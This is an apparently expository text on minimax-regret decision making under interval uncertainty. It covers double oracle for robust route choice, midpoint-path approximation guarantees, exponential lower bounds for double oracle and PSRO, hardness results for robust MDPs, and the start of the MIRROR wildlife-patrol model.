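When the agent is choosing a route and each travel cost lies in a known interval, each player can find an exact best reply with a single shortest-path search, so nature doesn't need a learned or approximate oracle. Gilbert and Spanjaard built a double oracle algorithm on these two searches and tested it on road networks with up to 800,000 edges.

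The network consists of junctions connected by one-way edges. The agent's policies are the paths from a start to a destination. Each edge e has a lowest cost, low(e), and a highest cost, high(e). Its actual cost can be anywhere between them, whatever the other edges cost.

### How nature finds the worst costs

Suppose the agent plays a mixture of paths, and let p(e) be the probability that its path uses edge e. To create regret, nature needs a comparison path y that turns out much cheaper than the agent's. Let y(e) be 1 if the comparison path uses edge e and 0 if it doesn't. If the edges have costs c(e), the agent's expected regret relative to y is

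Σ c(e) [p(e) − y(e)].

Each cost appears in its own term, so nature can set the costs one at a time. If the comparison path uses an edge, the bracket is p(e) − 1, which is never positive, so nature does best with the lowest cost. On every other edge the bracket is p(e), which is never negative, so nature does best with the highest cost. Nature therefore only has to pick a comparison path, set the edges on it to their lowest costs and set all other edges to their highest.

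With costs set this way, the expected regret is

Σ over all edges of high(e) p(e) − Σ over the edges of y of [low(e) + p(e) (high(e) − low(e))].

The first sum is the same for every comparison path, so nature chooses the path with the smallest second sum. This is the shortest path when each edge costs the amount in square brackets. In this search, an edge has its lowest cost if the agent never uses it and its highest if the agent always does.

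Suppose a network has two intermediate junctions, X and Y. The agent can go via X alone, via Y alone, or via both, taking a link from X to Y. In this example, it goes via X alone half of the time and via both the other half.

| Edge | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Probability that the agent uses it | Cost in nature's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to X | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| X to destination | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 |
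| Start to Y | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Y to destination | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| X to Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In nature's search, the path via X has length 10, the path via Y 7 and the path via both 10.5. Nature picks the path via Y, sets its two edges to 3 each and sets all other edges to their highest costs. The path via Y then costs 6, while the agent's path costs 12 or 10, so the agent's expected regret is 5.

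Nature causes more regret by setting the cost of the edge from Y to the destination at 3 instead of 5, even though the agent sometimes uses that edge. If nature raised the cost of every edge that the agent uses, including this one, the path via Y would cost 8 and the agent's cost would be 12 either way, so its regret would be only 4. Lowering the edge to 3 reduces the agent's cost by 2 half of the time, but it reduces the cost of the comparison path by 2 every time.

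All of this depends on the costs varying independently. If constraints link them, nature can't set each edge's cost separately. Mastin and colleagues prove that linked costs can make nature's search NP-hard. Their constraints in effect leave each junction one free edge in and one free edge out, so finding the worst costs would reveal whether a network has a path that visits every junction exactly once, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

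The assumption that road costs vary independently is also the least realistic part of the model. *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model* (Klasing, Mömke and Naquin, 2026) motivates interval costs with a postal worker whose travel times depend on traffic and rain. Rain slows most roads at once, but in the interval model nature can slow one road and leave the next one clear. Allowing combinations that can't occur may make the model overstate the worst-case regret, but never understate it.

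### How the agent replies

The agent's oracle is simpler. Only average costs matter to it, so it runs a shortest-path search on those.

The lower bound ℓ also depends on the lowest achievable cost in each environment. For environments that nature's oracle has built, this is the cost of the comparison path, so the algorithm already has it. The comparison path must be the cheapest because the oracle maximizes regret, and a cheaper path would have increased it.

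Average costs also lie within their intervals, so they are a permitted environment. Apart from the arbitrary starting path, the algorithm therefore adds only paths that are optimal for some permitted costs. This helps because the other paths are hard to rule out in advance. Gilbert and Spanjaard point out that even deciding whether an edge lies on any potentially optimal path is NP-complete.

Both oracles use Dijkstra's algorithm. Gilbert and Spanjaard run it from both ends of the journey at once, so a search often covers only a small part of the network.

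### Why a mixture is easier to find than a single path

Nature's reply depends only on the probabilities p(e), not on which mixture of paths produces them. These probabilities form a unit flow from the start to the destination, with inflow equal to outflow at every other junction. For each comparison path, the agent's regret is a linear function of the flow, so minimising the largest regret is a linear program.

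The program has a constraint for every comparison path, which is too many to list, but nature's oracle can find the most violated one with a single search. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, needs only this oracle to run in polynomial time. Mastin and colleagues use this to prove that the randomised problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the ordinary one can. The resulting flow splits into a mixture of no more paths than there are edges.

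To find the best fixed path, we would solve the same program with every p(e) equal to 0 or 1. This requirement makes the problem NP-hard. In the example, nature has three environments to consider, one for each path it can make cheap. The agent's regrets are:

| Agent's path | Path via X made cheap | Path via Y made cheap | Path via both made cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via X | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Via Y | 6 | 0 | 3 |
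| Via both | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The best fixed path goes via both junctions and has a worst-case regret of 4. The best mixture divides its probability equally between the other two paths and has a worst-case expected regret of 3. So the best mixture can leave out the best fixed path, and picking the most likely path from the mixture may not find it.

Double oracle finds the same game value as the linear program, but it is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Gilbert and Spanjaard argue that it is often faster in practice.

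If the ordinary problem is NP-hard, as with the travelling salesman problem, each call to an oracle takes a lot of computation and the fixed problem becomes harder still. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, prove that for a large class of such problems, the fixed minimax regret version with interval costs is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice that holds up against every reply?" and is widely believed to be larger than NP. If it is, no polynomial-time algorithm can convert any of these regret problems into an equivalent integer program.

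### The midpoint path

Setting every travel cost to the midpoint of its interval and finding the shortest path gives a reasonable fixed path with much less computation. Adam Kasperski and Paweł Zieliński proved in 2006 that the worst-case regret of this path is at most twice that of the best fixed path.

Mastin and colleagues give a proof based on the game. Let m be the midpoint path, and suppose that nature chooses between two environments with equal probability. In the first, the edges of m have their lowest costs and all other edges have their highest. The second reverses this.

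- The average cost of every edge is its midpoint, so m is a best reply to the mixture.
- In the first environment, m is the cheapest path and has no regret. It was already cheapest at the midpoints, and its advantage has only grown.
- In the second environment, m has its worst regret, R.

The agent's best reply therefore has an expected regret of R/2, so the game value is at least R/2. The best fixed path's worst-case regret can't be below the game value, so R is at most twice that regret.

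In the example, when each travel cost is set to its midpoint, the paths through only X and only Y each cost 8, and the path through both X and Y costs 8.5. The midpoint method therefore picks one of the first two paths, which has a maximum regret of 6, although a maximum regret of 4 was possible.

The factor of 2 holds for every network, but the midpoint path does better on most. Chassein and Goerigk (2014), in *A New Bound for the Midpoint Solution in Minmax Regret Optimization*, calculate a separate guarantee for each network. As in the proof above, nature tosses a coin between two opposite environments, where each edge has its lowest cost in one and its highest in the other. But Chassein and Goerigk search for the pair that gives the highest lower bound. Since the midpoint path is a best reply to every such pair, this is the pair with the lowest average optimal cost.

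They answer it by doubling every edge, with one copy at the lowest cost and the other at the highest, and finding two paths that share no copy and have the lowest total cost. An edge used by the optimal path in only one environment can have its low cost there, but if the optimal paths in both environments use the same edge, one of them must take it at the high cost. Suurballe's algorithm finds the pair in about the time two ordinary searches take. On their test networks, the guarantee averaged between 1.53 and 1.94, and *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) gives the usual value as about 1.6 to 1.7.

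Gilbert and Spanjaard let nature use any mixture, so their bound is the game value itself, the highest bound this kind of argument can give. Even this bound can overstate how far the midpoint path is from optimal. In the example, it guarantees only a factor of 6/3 = 2, while the true factor is 6/4 = 1.5. In the shorter version of their paper, Mastin and colleagues conclude from such gaps that no approximation method based on this linear program can guarantee a factor below 2 for all networks.

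Klasing and colleagues call the midpoint technique "general and very elegant", but it requires solving the ordinary problem exactly. For NP-hard problems, they use a weaker guarantee, in which the cost in every environment is at most α times the best cost there plus β times the minimax regret. Methods with this guarantee were known for only two NP-hard problems, travelling salesman and Steiner tree, and they add one for a version of set cover.

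### Few competing paths, or many

Gilbert and Spanjaard compared double oracle with two other ways of computing the game value. One is a compact linear program with a variable for the flow on each edge and another for the distance to each junction. The other is a cutting-plane method, which starts with a few of the path constraints and adds violated ones found by an oracle. They also timed a mixed-integer program (one where some variables must be whole numbers) that finds the best fixed path.

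The experiments used two kinds of artificial network and two real road networks. In the random networks below, each pair of junctions is joined with probability one half. In the layered networks, each layer has ten junctions, all connected to every junction in the next layer. The road networks are maps of New York City and the San Francisco Bay Area, with random start and end points. Their cost intervals are invented and extend at most 10 per cent either side of each road's length. Times are averages over 100 runs, in seconds, and those for the cutting-plane method are from the faster of two versions.

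| Network | Double oracle | Linear program | Cutting planes | Best fixed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500 junctions | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 8.7 |
| Random, 1,000 junctions | 0.15 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 59.9 |
| Layered, 1,002 junctions | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Layered, 2,002 junctions | 52.7 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 22.8 |
| New York, 264,346 junctions | 48.7 | 107.1 | 253.2 | not reported |
| San Francisco Bay, 321,270 junctions | 11.6 | 90.6 | 29.4 | not reported |

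On the larger random network, double oracle was 47 times as fast as the linear program. On the larger layered network, it was 20 times slower than the linear program. It also took more than twice as long to calculate a lower bound there as the mixed-integer program took to find the best fixed path.

The difference comes from how many paths could plausibly be the cheapest, since the total number of paths is astronomical in both kinds of network. In a random network, a path with few edges usually beats one with many, whatever the exact costs, so both players soon run out of useful replies. In a layered network, every path has the same number of edges. With 200 layers of ten junctions, there are 10²⁰⁰ paths, and a small change in costs can make a different one the cheapest.

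The two methods also store a mixture differently. The linear program records how often the agent uses each edge, and the larger layered network has only about 20,000 edges. Double oracle has to build the same frequencies from complete paths, so it may need very many paths. In the random networks, double oracle needs only a few paths, while the linear program has to include hundreds of thousands of edges that no sensible path would use.

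The layered networks also had wider cost intervals, which could have made more paths competitive. But wide intervals did little harm on random networks in a later test, so the layered shape is probably the main cause.

Double oracle was the fastest method on both road networks on average, but its run times varied widely. On New York, they ranged from 0.14 to 334 seconds, while the linear program never took more than 231. Solving New York also took four times as long as solving the larger San Francisco network, possibly because New York's street grid offers many routes of nearly equal length.

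### Stopping after a few rounds

The algorithm can be stopped early because the agent's reply gives a valid lower bound in every round. The table shows the midpoint path's guarantee, which is the path's worst regret divided by the lower bound. A value of 1 would prove that the path is optimal.

| Network | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds | At the end | Chassein and Goerigk's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
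| Random, 1,000 junctions | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| Layered, 2,002 junctions | none | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| New York | 3.03 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.96 |
| San Francisco Bay | 1.70 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.94 |

On New York, 20 rounds took 8 seconds, a sixth of the full run time, and gave a guarantee almost as good as the full run's. On the layered network, 20 rounds took 0.6 seconds and the full run took 53 seconds, but the extra time improved the guarantee from 1.34 to 1.10.

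Five rounds were too few. On the layered network, the lower bound was still zero in every run, so it gave no guarantee. The New York average of 3.03 includes one run with a value of 82.8. Gilbert and Spanjaard report the bound from the latest round, so keeping the highest bound so far, as McMahan recommended, might have helped. Chassein and Goerigk's bound is a useful fallback because it takes less than a second to compute on every network in the table.

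The midpoint path did nearly as well as the best fixed path. On the layered network, its worst regret averaged 1.10 times the game value, compared with 1.04 times for the best fixed path, a difference of about 6 per cent. On the random network, the figures were 1.28 and 1.26, a difference of about 2 per cent. In these tests, someone who needed one good route would have gained little from solving the game except evidence that the midpoint path was good.

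### Finding the best fixed path

To guarantee finding the best fixed path, Gilbert and Spanjaard use the game value in a branch and bound search. The search repeatedly splits the paths into those that use a particular edge and those that don't. For each group, it calculates a lower bound on each path's worst-case regret. If that bound is at least as high as the worst-case regret of a path it has already found, it discards the group.

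In the example, the search starts with a lower bound of 3 and the midpoint path via X, which has a worst regret of 6. It splits on the edge from the start to X. Only the path via Y avoids this edge, and its worst regret is also 6. Between the two paths that use the edge, the agent's best strategy is to always take the one via both junctions, which gives a game value of 4. So no path that uses the edge can have a worst regret below 4. The search ends because the path via both junctions achieves this value.

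Within a group, the agent's oracle may return only paths from that group. Nature's comparison path can still be any path in the network, since regret is measured against all of them. After a split, each new game therefore starts with every environment found so far, along with the previously found paths that belong to its group.

The tighter bound makes the search faster on large random networks. On networks with 10,000 junctions and few edges, the search examined 4.4 groups on average and took 0.12 seconds, compared with 16.2 groups and 1.0 seconds with Chassein and Goerigk's bound. When the cost intervals were twice as wide, the search took 0.26 seconds with the tighter bound, 3.3 seconds with Chassein and Goerigk's, and 39 seconds with an older, simpler bound, which required examining over 3,000 groups.

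On layered networks, searches using Chassein and Goerigk's bound were usually slightly faster than those using the game value, but both were generally slower than solving the mixed-integer program unless the layers were wide. In Chassein and Goerigk's own earlier tests on layered networks with 122 junctions, five to a layer, their bound cut the search time from 441 seconds to 5, but a commercial solver solved the mixed-integer program in less than 0.1 seconds.

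## Games on which double oracle is exponentially slow

Double oracle was slow on the layered networks because it had to add path after path. It is far slower on the games that Zhang and Sandholm construct, where the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

The bounds cover two ways of describing a game. In a partially observable stochastic game, a state changes at each step in response to both players' actions, and each player sees only part of it. A few states and short rules can describe a game with a huge number of strategies. An extensive-form game is a tree of every possible course of play, such as the tree for a small card game.

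The definition of double oracle doesn't say which reply to use when several are equally good, or which equilibrium to use when a restricted game has several. The bounds for partially observable stochastic games hold however the algorithm breaks these ties, but those for extensive-form games assume adversarial tie-breaking, meaning that ties are always broken in the way that slows the algorithm down.

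### Guess-the-string

In guess-the-string, an evader picks a string of n bits and a guesser tries to name it. The guesser wins 1 from the evader if the guess is right, and otherwise both get 0. The players can choose their strings one bit at a time without seeing each other's choices, so the game's state only needs to record whether all the bits so far have matched. The rules stay short as n grows, but each player has 2ⁿ strategies.

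In the only equilibrium, both players choose strings uniformly at random. The guesser would otherwise name whichever string the evader chose most often, and the evader would switch to any string the guesser named less often than the others. Both populations must therefore contain all 2ⁿ strings before the algorithm can reach the equilibrium. It adds at most one string per player per round, so it needs about 2ⁿ rounds, regardless of its starting strings or how it breaks ties.

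That bound is for an exact solution. An evader who mixes 100 strings equally is caught at most 1 per cent of the time, whether there are a thousand possible strings or a billion. About 1/ε strings are enough to get within ε of optimal, so double oracle might not need many rounds if a small error is acceptable.

How quickly double oracle finds such a mixture depends on how the evader's oracle breaks ties. Suppose the evader's population contains one string that the guesser's lacks. In the restricted game, the evader plays that string and is never caught. The guesser's oracle then returns the same string. The evader's oracle can return any string that the guesser isn't currently naming, because all of them are equally safe. If it returns a new one, the evader again has a string that the guesser lacks, and the next round repeats the pattern.

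Alternatively, a player can add a reply only if it improves that player's payoff. The evader is already safe, so it adds nothing and the guesser catches up. The table follows the algorithm on two-bit strings when both players start with the same string. It shows the probability that the best possible guess catches the evader's current mixture.

| Round | New string added at every tie | Replies added only if they improve the payoff |
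|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/4 (end) | 1/3 |
| 6 | – | 1 |
| 7 | – | 1/4 (end) |

With the stricter rule, the algorithm takes seven rounds instead of five, and seven is the maximum for a game with four strategies per player, but it finds a useful mixture much sooner. With 20-bit strings, after 199 rounds it would have a mixture with which the evader is caught at most 1 per cent of the time, provided that it keeps the best mixture so far. If it added a new string at every tie, the evader would still be playing a single string after a million rounds.

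### The bigger-number game

Double oracle needs exponentially many rounds to solve guess-the-string exactly because the equilibrium uses every strategy. It also takes exponentially long to find the equilibrium of the bigger-number game, even though that equilibrium uses only one strategy.

Each player names a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 2 if it is bigger by exactly one, and 1 if it is bigger by more. Equal numbers win nothing. With two bits, the row player's payoffs are:

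| Row player's number | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both players should name the top number, because it never loses. Suppose double oracle starts with both players at 0. The best reply to 0 is 1, because naming 1 wins 2 and naming any larger number wins only 1. With 0 and 1 in the populations, both players name 1, and the best reply to that is 2. Each round adds only the next number, so double oracle needs 2ⁿ − 1 rounds to reach the top. With 20 bits, that's over a million rounds.

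This game also has short rules. The players can name their numbers in binary, starting with the most significant digit. At each digit, the lead doubles and then changes by at most one. A lead of two or more can therefore never shrink to one, so the game only has to record who is ahead, if anyone, and whether the lead is exactly one or larger.

No ties arise during the climb, so a better tie-breaking rule wouldn't help. Adding replies only when they improve the payoff wouldn't help either, since every reply during the climb improves it by 2. Stopping early is also no use, because each player could gain 2, the largest payoff in the game, by deviating until they reach the top. The gap between the bounds is therefore 4 in every round before that, and then drops to 0.

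An algorithm that started at the top would finish immediately, but a random start doesn't help much. The best reply to any mixture is at most one above the largest number in it, so the largest number in either population rises by at most one per round. If both players start at random, the larger of their numbers is on average about two thirds of the way up, which leaves roughly a third of the climb.

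### The k-state matching game

Neither game gives an exponential bound for extensive-form games. The game tree for guess-the-string has a separate branch for every string, so it is at least as large as the number of strategies. A matching game with k states has far more strategies than its tree has branches.

In a simple version, chance picks one of k states with equal probability and shows it to both players. Each player then chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match. The tree has only 4k endings, because each state has four possible pairs of choices. But a pure strategy specifies a choice for each state, so each player has 2ᵏ pure strategies. With 30 states, the tree has 120 endings and each player has more than a billion pure strategies.

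The equilibrium needs only two strategies per player, whereas in guess-the-string it needs many. A player's expected payoff depends only on how often it chooses heads in each state, and it can get the right frequencies by mixing "always heads" and "always tails" equally. If double oracle starts with both players always choosing heads, player 2 adds "always tails" in round 1 and player 1 adds it in round 2. In round 3, both players have the equilibrium mixture.

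However, the algorithm may not stop there. Against this mixture, all 2ᵏ strategies win half the time, so each is a best reply. An oracle that breaks ties adversarially returns a new one every round. The same mixture remains an equilibrium of each larger restricted game, and if the solver keeps returning it, the algorithm adds every strategy before stopping.

Here, the stopping test alone causes the exponential number of rounds. The two bounds are equal in round 3, so an algorithm that compares them stops there with an exact solution, as does one that adds only improving replies.

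If the algorithm adds only improving replies, it still needs exponentially many rounds to solve guess-the-string exactly and to find even a rough solution of the bigger-number game. It no longer needs that many to solve this version of the matching game or to solve guess-the-string approximately.

### Do the bounds apply to regret?

Zhang and Sandholm state their bounds for ordinary payoffs. The following argument extends those bounds to regret and is not one of their results.

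If the agent's best achievable payoff is the same number V against every pure strategy of its opponent, regret equals V minus payoff, so minimax regret and maximin return agree. The payoff game and the regret game then have the same best replies and equilibria, so double oracle can add the same strategies in the same order in both. Any lower bound on the number of rounds for one game therefore also holds for the other.

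Guess-the-string meets the condition, with the agent as the evader and nature as the guesser. The agent could have avoided any string nature names, so V is 0 and the agent's regret is 1 if it is caught and 0 if it isn't. Mastin and colleagues' 1/k bound is also tight in this example, with 2ⁿ items in place of k. In the matching game, the agent is player 1. It could have matched any strategy of player 2 in every state, so V is 1 and regret is the probability of a mismatch.

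The bigger-number game doesn't meet the condition. The best payoff is 2 against every number except the top one, against which it is 0. With two bits, the regrets are:

| Agent's number | Nature names 0 | Nature names 1 | Nature names 2 | Nature names 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is different too. Naming the top number is no longer always the agent's best choice, because if nature names 0, the agent would have done better by naming 1.

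The populations still climb, though. Suppose neither contains a number within one of the top, and let M be the largest number in the agent's population.

- Nature's best reply is at most M + 1. That number causes a regret of 4 against M and 3 against anything smaller. Larger numbers below the top cause only 3, and the top number causes only 1.
- The agent's best reply is at most one above nature's largest number. Anything bigger has a regret of 1 against everything nature has, while the number just above nature's largest has a regret of 0 against that number and 1 against the rest.

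So if both players start at 0, the populations again rise by at most one number per round. Until the agent reaches the number just below the top, nature can name M + 1 and cause a regret of at least 3, whereas the agent could limit its regret to 1 by naming the top number. Double oracle therefore needs at least 2ⁿ − 2 rounds to bring the agent's worst-case regret within 2 of the best possible. This means a regret game can be as slow to solve as an ordinary one, even when the user accepts a rough answer.

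### Would a different algorithm be faster?

The three games were chosen to be hard for double oracle, so another algorithm might do better with the same two oracles. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves a limit on how much better. It considers games in which each player has N strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm can look up the payoff for any pair of strategies and call a best-response oracle for either player, and each operation takes one unit of time. On some of these games, no algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably get within 1/4 of the equilibrium payoff in less than about √N time. The paper also gives an algorithm that gets within ε in about √N/ε² time, ignoring logarithmic factors.

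√N is much smaller than N. For 40-bit strings, N is about a trillion and √N is about a million. But √N is 2^(n/2), so it still grows exponentially in n.

This limit applies to an algorithm that knows nothing about the game except what the oracles return. A game with an exponential lower bound for oracle methods can therefore still be easy to solve by other means. Anyone who reads the rules of the bigger-number game can solve it at once. The linear program for route choice can be solved in polynomial time because it uses the fact that a path's cost is the sum of its edges' costs.

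Other guarantees depend on how many strategies the algorithm ends up with. Online Double Oracle, a variant from 2022, adjusts the weights a little at a time instead of solving each restricted game. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) reports that Online Double Oracle's exploitability after T learning rounds is at most on the order of √(k ln k / T), where k is the size of the larger final population. This guarantee is useful if k is small, but in the bigger-number game k has to reach nearly 2ⁿ before the players get from 0 to the top, so T must be exponential too.

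### Changing how the population is weighted

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a generalisation of double oracle, allow any rule for weighting the population, not just an equilibrium of the restricted game. For example, PSRO can weight all strategies equally, so that the oracle looks for a reply that does well on average against the strategies found so far.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that every such rule can fail if it uses only the payoffs within the current population. For any rule of this kind, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies on which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, which takes at least N − 1 steps. The theorem assumes exact best responses, so the failure isn't due to poorly trained ones.

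The proof fills in the payoff matrix while the algorithm runs. Whenever the rule produces a mixture, the proof tries to invent a new strategy with three properties:

- It is the best reply to the current mixture, so the oracle returns it now.
- It is not a best reply to any earlier mixture, so the oracle would not have returned it before.
- It beats every strategy already in the population.

If this continues up to N strategies, the last one beats all the others, so in equilibrium both players use it. The algorithm finds it last because the rule never receives any information about it.

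Sometimes the rule produces a mixture that an existing strategy already beats by a wide margin. The oracle then returns that strategy and the population doesn't grow. If this continues forever, the algorithm never reaches an equilibrium. For example, a rule that always puts all the weight on the oldest strategy gets the same reply in every round. The finite convergence proof shows that double oracle can't get stuck like this, so on its own worst-case game it has to add every strategy.

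A second theorem shows that the games need not be difficult. For any odd S up to N, there is a game with an equilibrium that uses S strategies, on which the given rule still performs as badly as possible. A different rule reaches equilibrium on the same game within S + 2 steps, or N − 1 if that is fewer. For example, with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses one, the given rule needs at least 99 steps if it succeeds at all, while the better rule needs at most three.

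The better rule is designed for the particular game and requires payoffs from the full game, which double oracle is meant to avoid computing. The theorem is therefore evidence that the choice of mixture can matter enormously, but it doesn't give a practical way to choose one. It also doesn't apply to every slow game. In the bigger-number game, the best reply to any mixture is at most one above its largest number, so even a rule that used all the payoffs could raise the largest number by at most one per iteration.

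These results measure slowness differently than Zhang and Sandholm do. N − 1 steps is linear in the number of strategies, and the constructed games may have no shorter description than their full payoff matrix. The constant-payoff argument also doesn't extend the theorems to regret, because when the equilibrium is a single strategy that beats all the others, the best payoff against it is 0, while the best payoff against any other strategy is positive.

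### When a single step is intractable

All of these bounds count steps and assume that each oracle call takes little computation. This is reasonable for route choice, where each call is a shortest-path search. But when the agent doesn't know what its actions will lead to, a single call can require solving an intractable problem.

The standard model for this is a robust Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, but the probabilities of moving between states are known only to lie in some set. Each permitted choice of probabilities is an environment. Under a memoryless deterministic policy, the agent takes the same action every time it reaches a given state.

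*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) gives a short proof that finding the best such policy is hard when the list of environments is finite. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The decision process has a state for each variable, where the agent's action sets that variable to true or false. Each clause has its own environment, in which the agent passes through the variables in order and succeeds as soon as one of its choices satisfies the clause.

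Any single clause is easy to satisfy, so each environment has a policy that succeeds in it. A policy has zero regret in every environment only if it satisfies all the clauses at once. Deciding whether the minimax regret is zero therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

A similar construction shows that the agent's oracle can be intractable. If nature mixes the clause environments equally, the agent's best reply is the policy that satisfies as many clauses as possible. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that deciding whether a policy can reach a given average reward across several decision processes is NP-complete, even if each episode lasts only three steps. Finding a policy guaranteed to achieve more than 7/8 of the best average is also NP-hard. When environments differ only in travel costs, the agent can average them into one and solve an ordinary planning problem, but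 this doesn't work when they differ in what actions lead to, because the agent stays in the same environment for the whole episode.

Nature's oracle is hard for a different reason. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) study the (s,a)-rectangular case, where nature can set the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. This resembles independent travel costs and usually makes robust planning much easier. In particular, the worst-case return of a fixed memoryless deterministic policy can be computed in polynomial time, as Suilen and Pérez (2026) discuss in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*.

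The worst-case regret of a fixed policy is much harder to compute. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether it is below a given limit is coNP-hard. One environment and a better policy for it are enough to show that the regret is too high, but there is no known short proof that no such environment exists. The difficulty comes from transitions that both the agent's policy and the comparison policy use. Regret would be higher if nature could make these transitions unfavourable for the agent's policy and favourable for the comparison policy, but it has to choose the same probabilities for both.

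In one of their examples, an action fails with an unknown probability x and otherwise leads to a goal. One policy returns to the start after a failure and tries again, while another gives up. With their rewards and discounting, trying again is better by

x(1 − x) / (4 − x).

This is zero if x is 0, because a second attempt is never needed, and zero if x is 1, because a second attempt never works. The largest difference is about 0.07, at x ≈ 0.54. If nature checked only the two ends of the range, which is enough for travel costs, it would find no regret in giving up rather than trying again.

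Choosing a policy to minimize worst-case regret is harder still. Engelen and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for memoryless deterministic policies, even in the rectangular case and even if the process is acyclic, meaning that the agent never returns to a state it has left. The fixed regret versions of many NP-hard problems are also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but here the ordinary planning problem with known probabilities is easy. Fixed routes with interval costs are easier to handle because a single search finds the worst regret of any candidate, whereas evaluating even one candidate in a robust decision process is hard.

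The proof encodes the question of whether some setting of the x variables makes a formula true for every setting of the y variables. The agent's actions set the x variables, and nature's probabilities set the y variables. Nature must also record a value for each occurrence of a variable in the formula. The comparison policy does well if the recorded values make the formula false, and the agent's policy does badly if those values agree with each other and with the agent's choices. Nature can therefore cause the maximum regret only if some setting of the y variables makes the formula false.

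This result is about committing to one deterministic policy, which is a different problem from solving the regret game. Engelen and colleagues also show that minimising worst-case regret over policies that randomise separately in each state is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. That still isn't quite the regret game, in which the agent draws one complete policy at the start and follows it throughout. In a single environment, a policy that randomises state by state can match the average return of any such draw, but the probabilities it needs may differ between environments. The hardness of nature's oracle does apply directly to double oracle, because the algorithm has to find the worst environment for a single fixed policy in its first round.

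## Planning ranger patrols with learned best responses

When exact best responses are too hard to compute, an oracle can learn approximate ones by trial and error. Xu and colleagues took this approach in MIRROR (short for "minimax regret robust oracle"), an algorithm that plans monthly patrols for rangers who protect wildlife but don't know which areas poachers prefer. MIRROR follows the double oracle method, but both oracles use reinforcement learning, so its guarantee depends on how well they are trained.

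### Double oracle with learned replies

MIRROR is a version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO for games with far too many situations to list. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random, and every round has three steps:

- For each player, a reinforcement learning program trains a new policy. In each training episode, it draws one of the opponent's policies from the opponent's current mixture and plays against it.
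- The new policies join the populations, and simulated games estimate the payoff of every new pair.
- A chosen rule converts the table of payoffs into a new mixture for each player.

If the rule picks an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is double oracle with learned best responses. If it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO is a form of fictitious play. If it puts all the weight on the opponent's latest policy, each player responds only to that policy.

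Lanctot and colleagues tried other rules because a policy trained against an equilibrium mixture learns nothing about situations the mixture never reaches. McMahan had also found this problem and gave every move a small probability. Lanctot and colleagues instead gave every policy in the population a minimum probability.

The drawback of learning is that nobody knows how far a trained policy is from the true best response. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists PSRO's total running time as unknown for this reason. In Lanctot and colleagues' tests on a small poker game, PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

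### The patrol model

Xu and colleagues divide a park into cells of one square kilometre. Each month, the rangers give every cell an amount of effort between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed a budget. The probability that poachers set a snare in cell i is

logistic(zᵢ + β × last month's effort in cell i + η × last month's effort in neighbouring cells).

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. The parameter zᵢ measures how attractive cell i is to poachers. The rangers know only a range for each zᵢ, and nature chooses the values. The coefficient β is negative because patrols deter poachers from returning to a cell, and η is positive because some of those poachers move to neighboring cells.

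If a cell has wildlife density w this month, its density next month is

max{0, w^ψ − α × (1 if there is a snare, otherwise 0) × (1 − next month's effort)},

where ψ is above 1 and represents natural growth, and α is the damage from a snare. The return is the expected total density at the end of the planning period. One oddity is that raising a number below 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. Sparse populations therefore shrink in this model even without poachers, and the results depend on the units of density.

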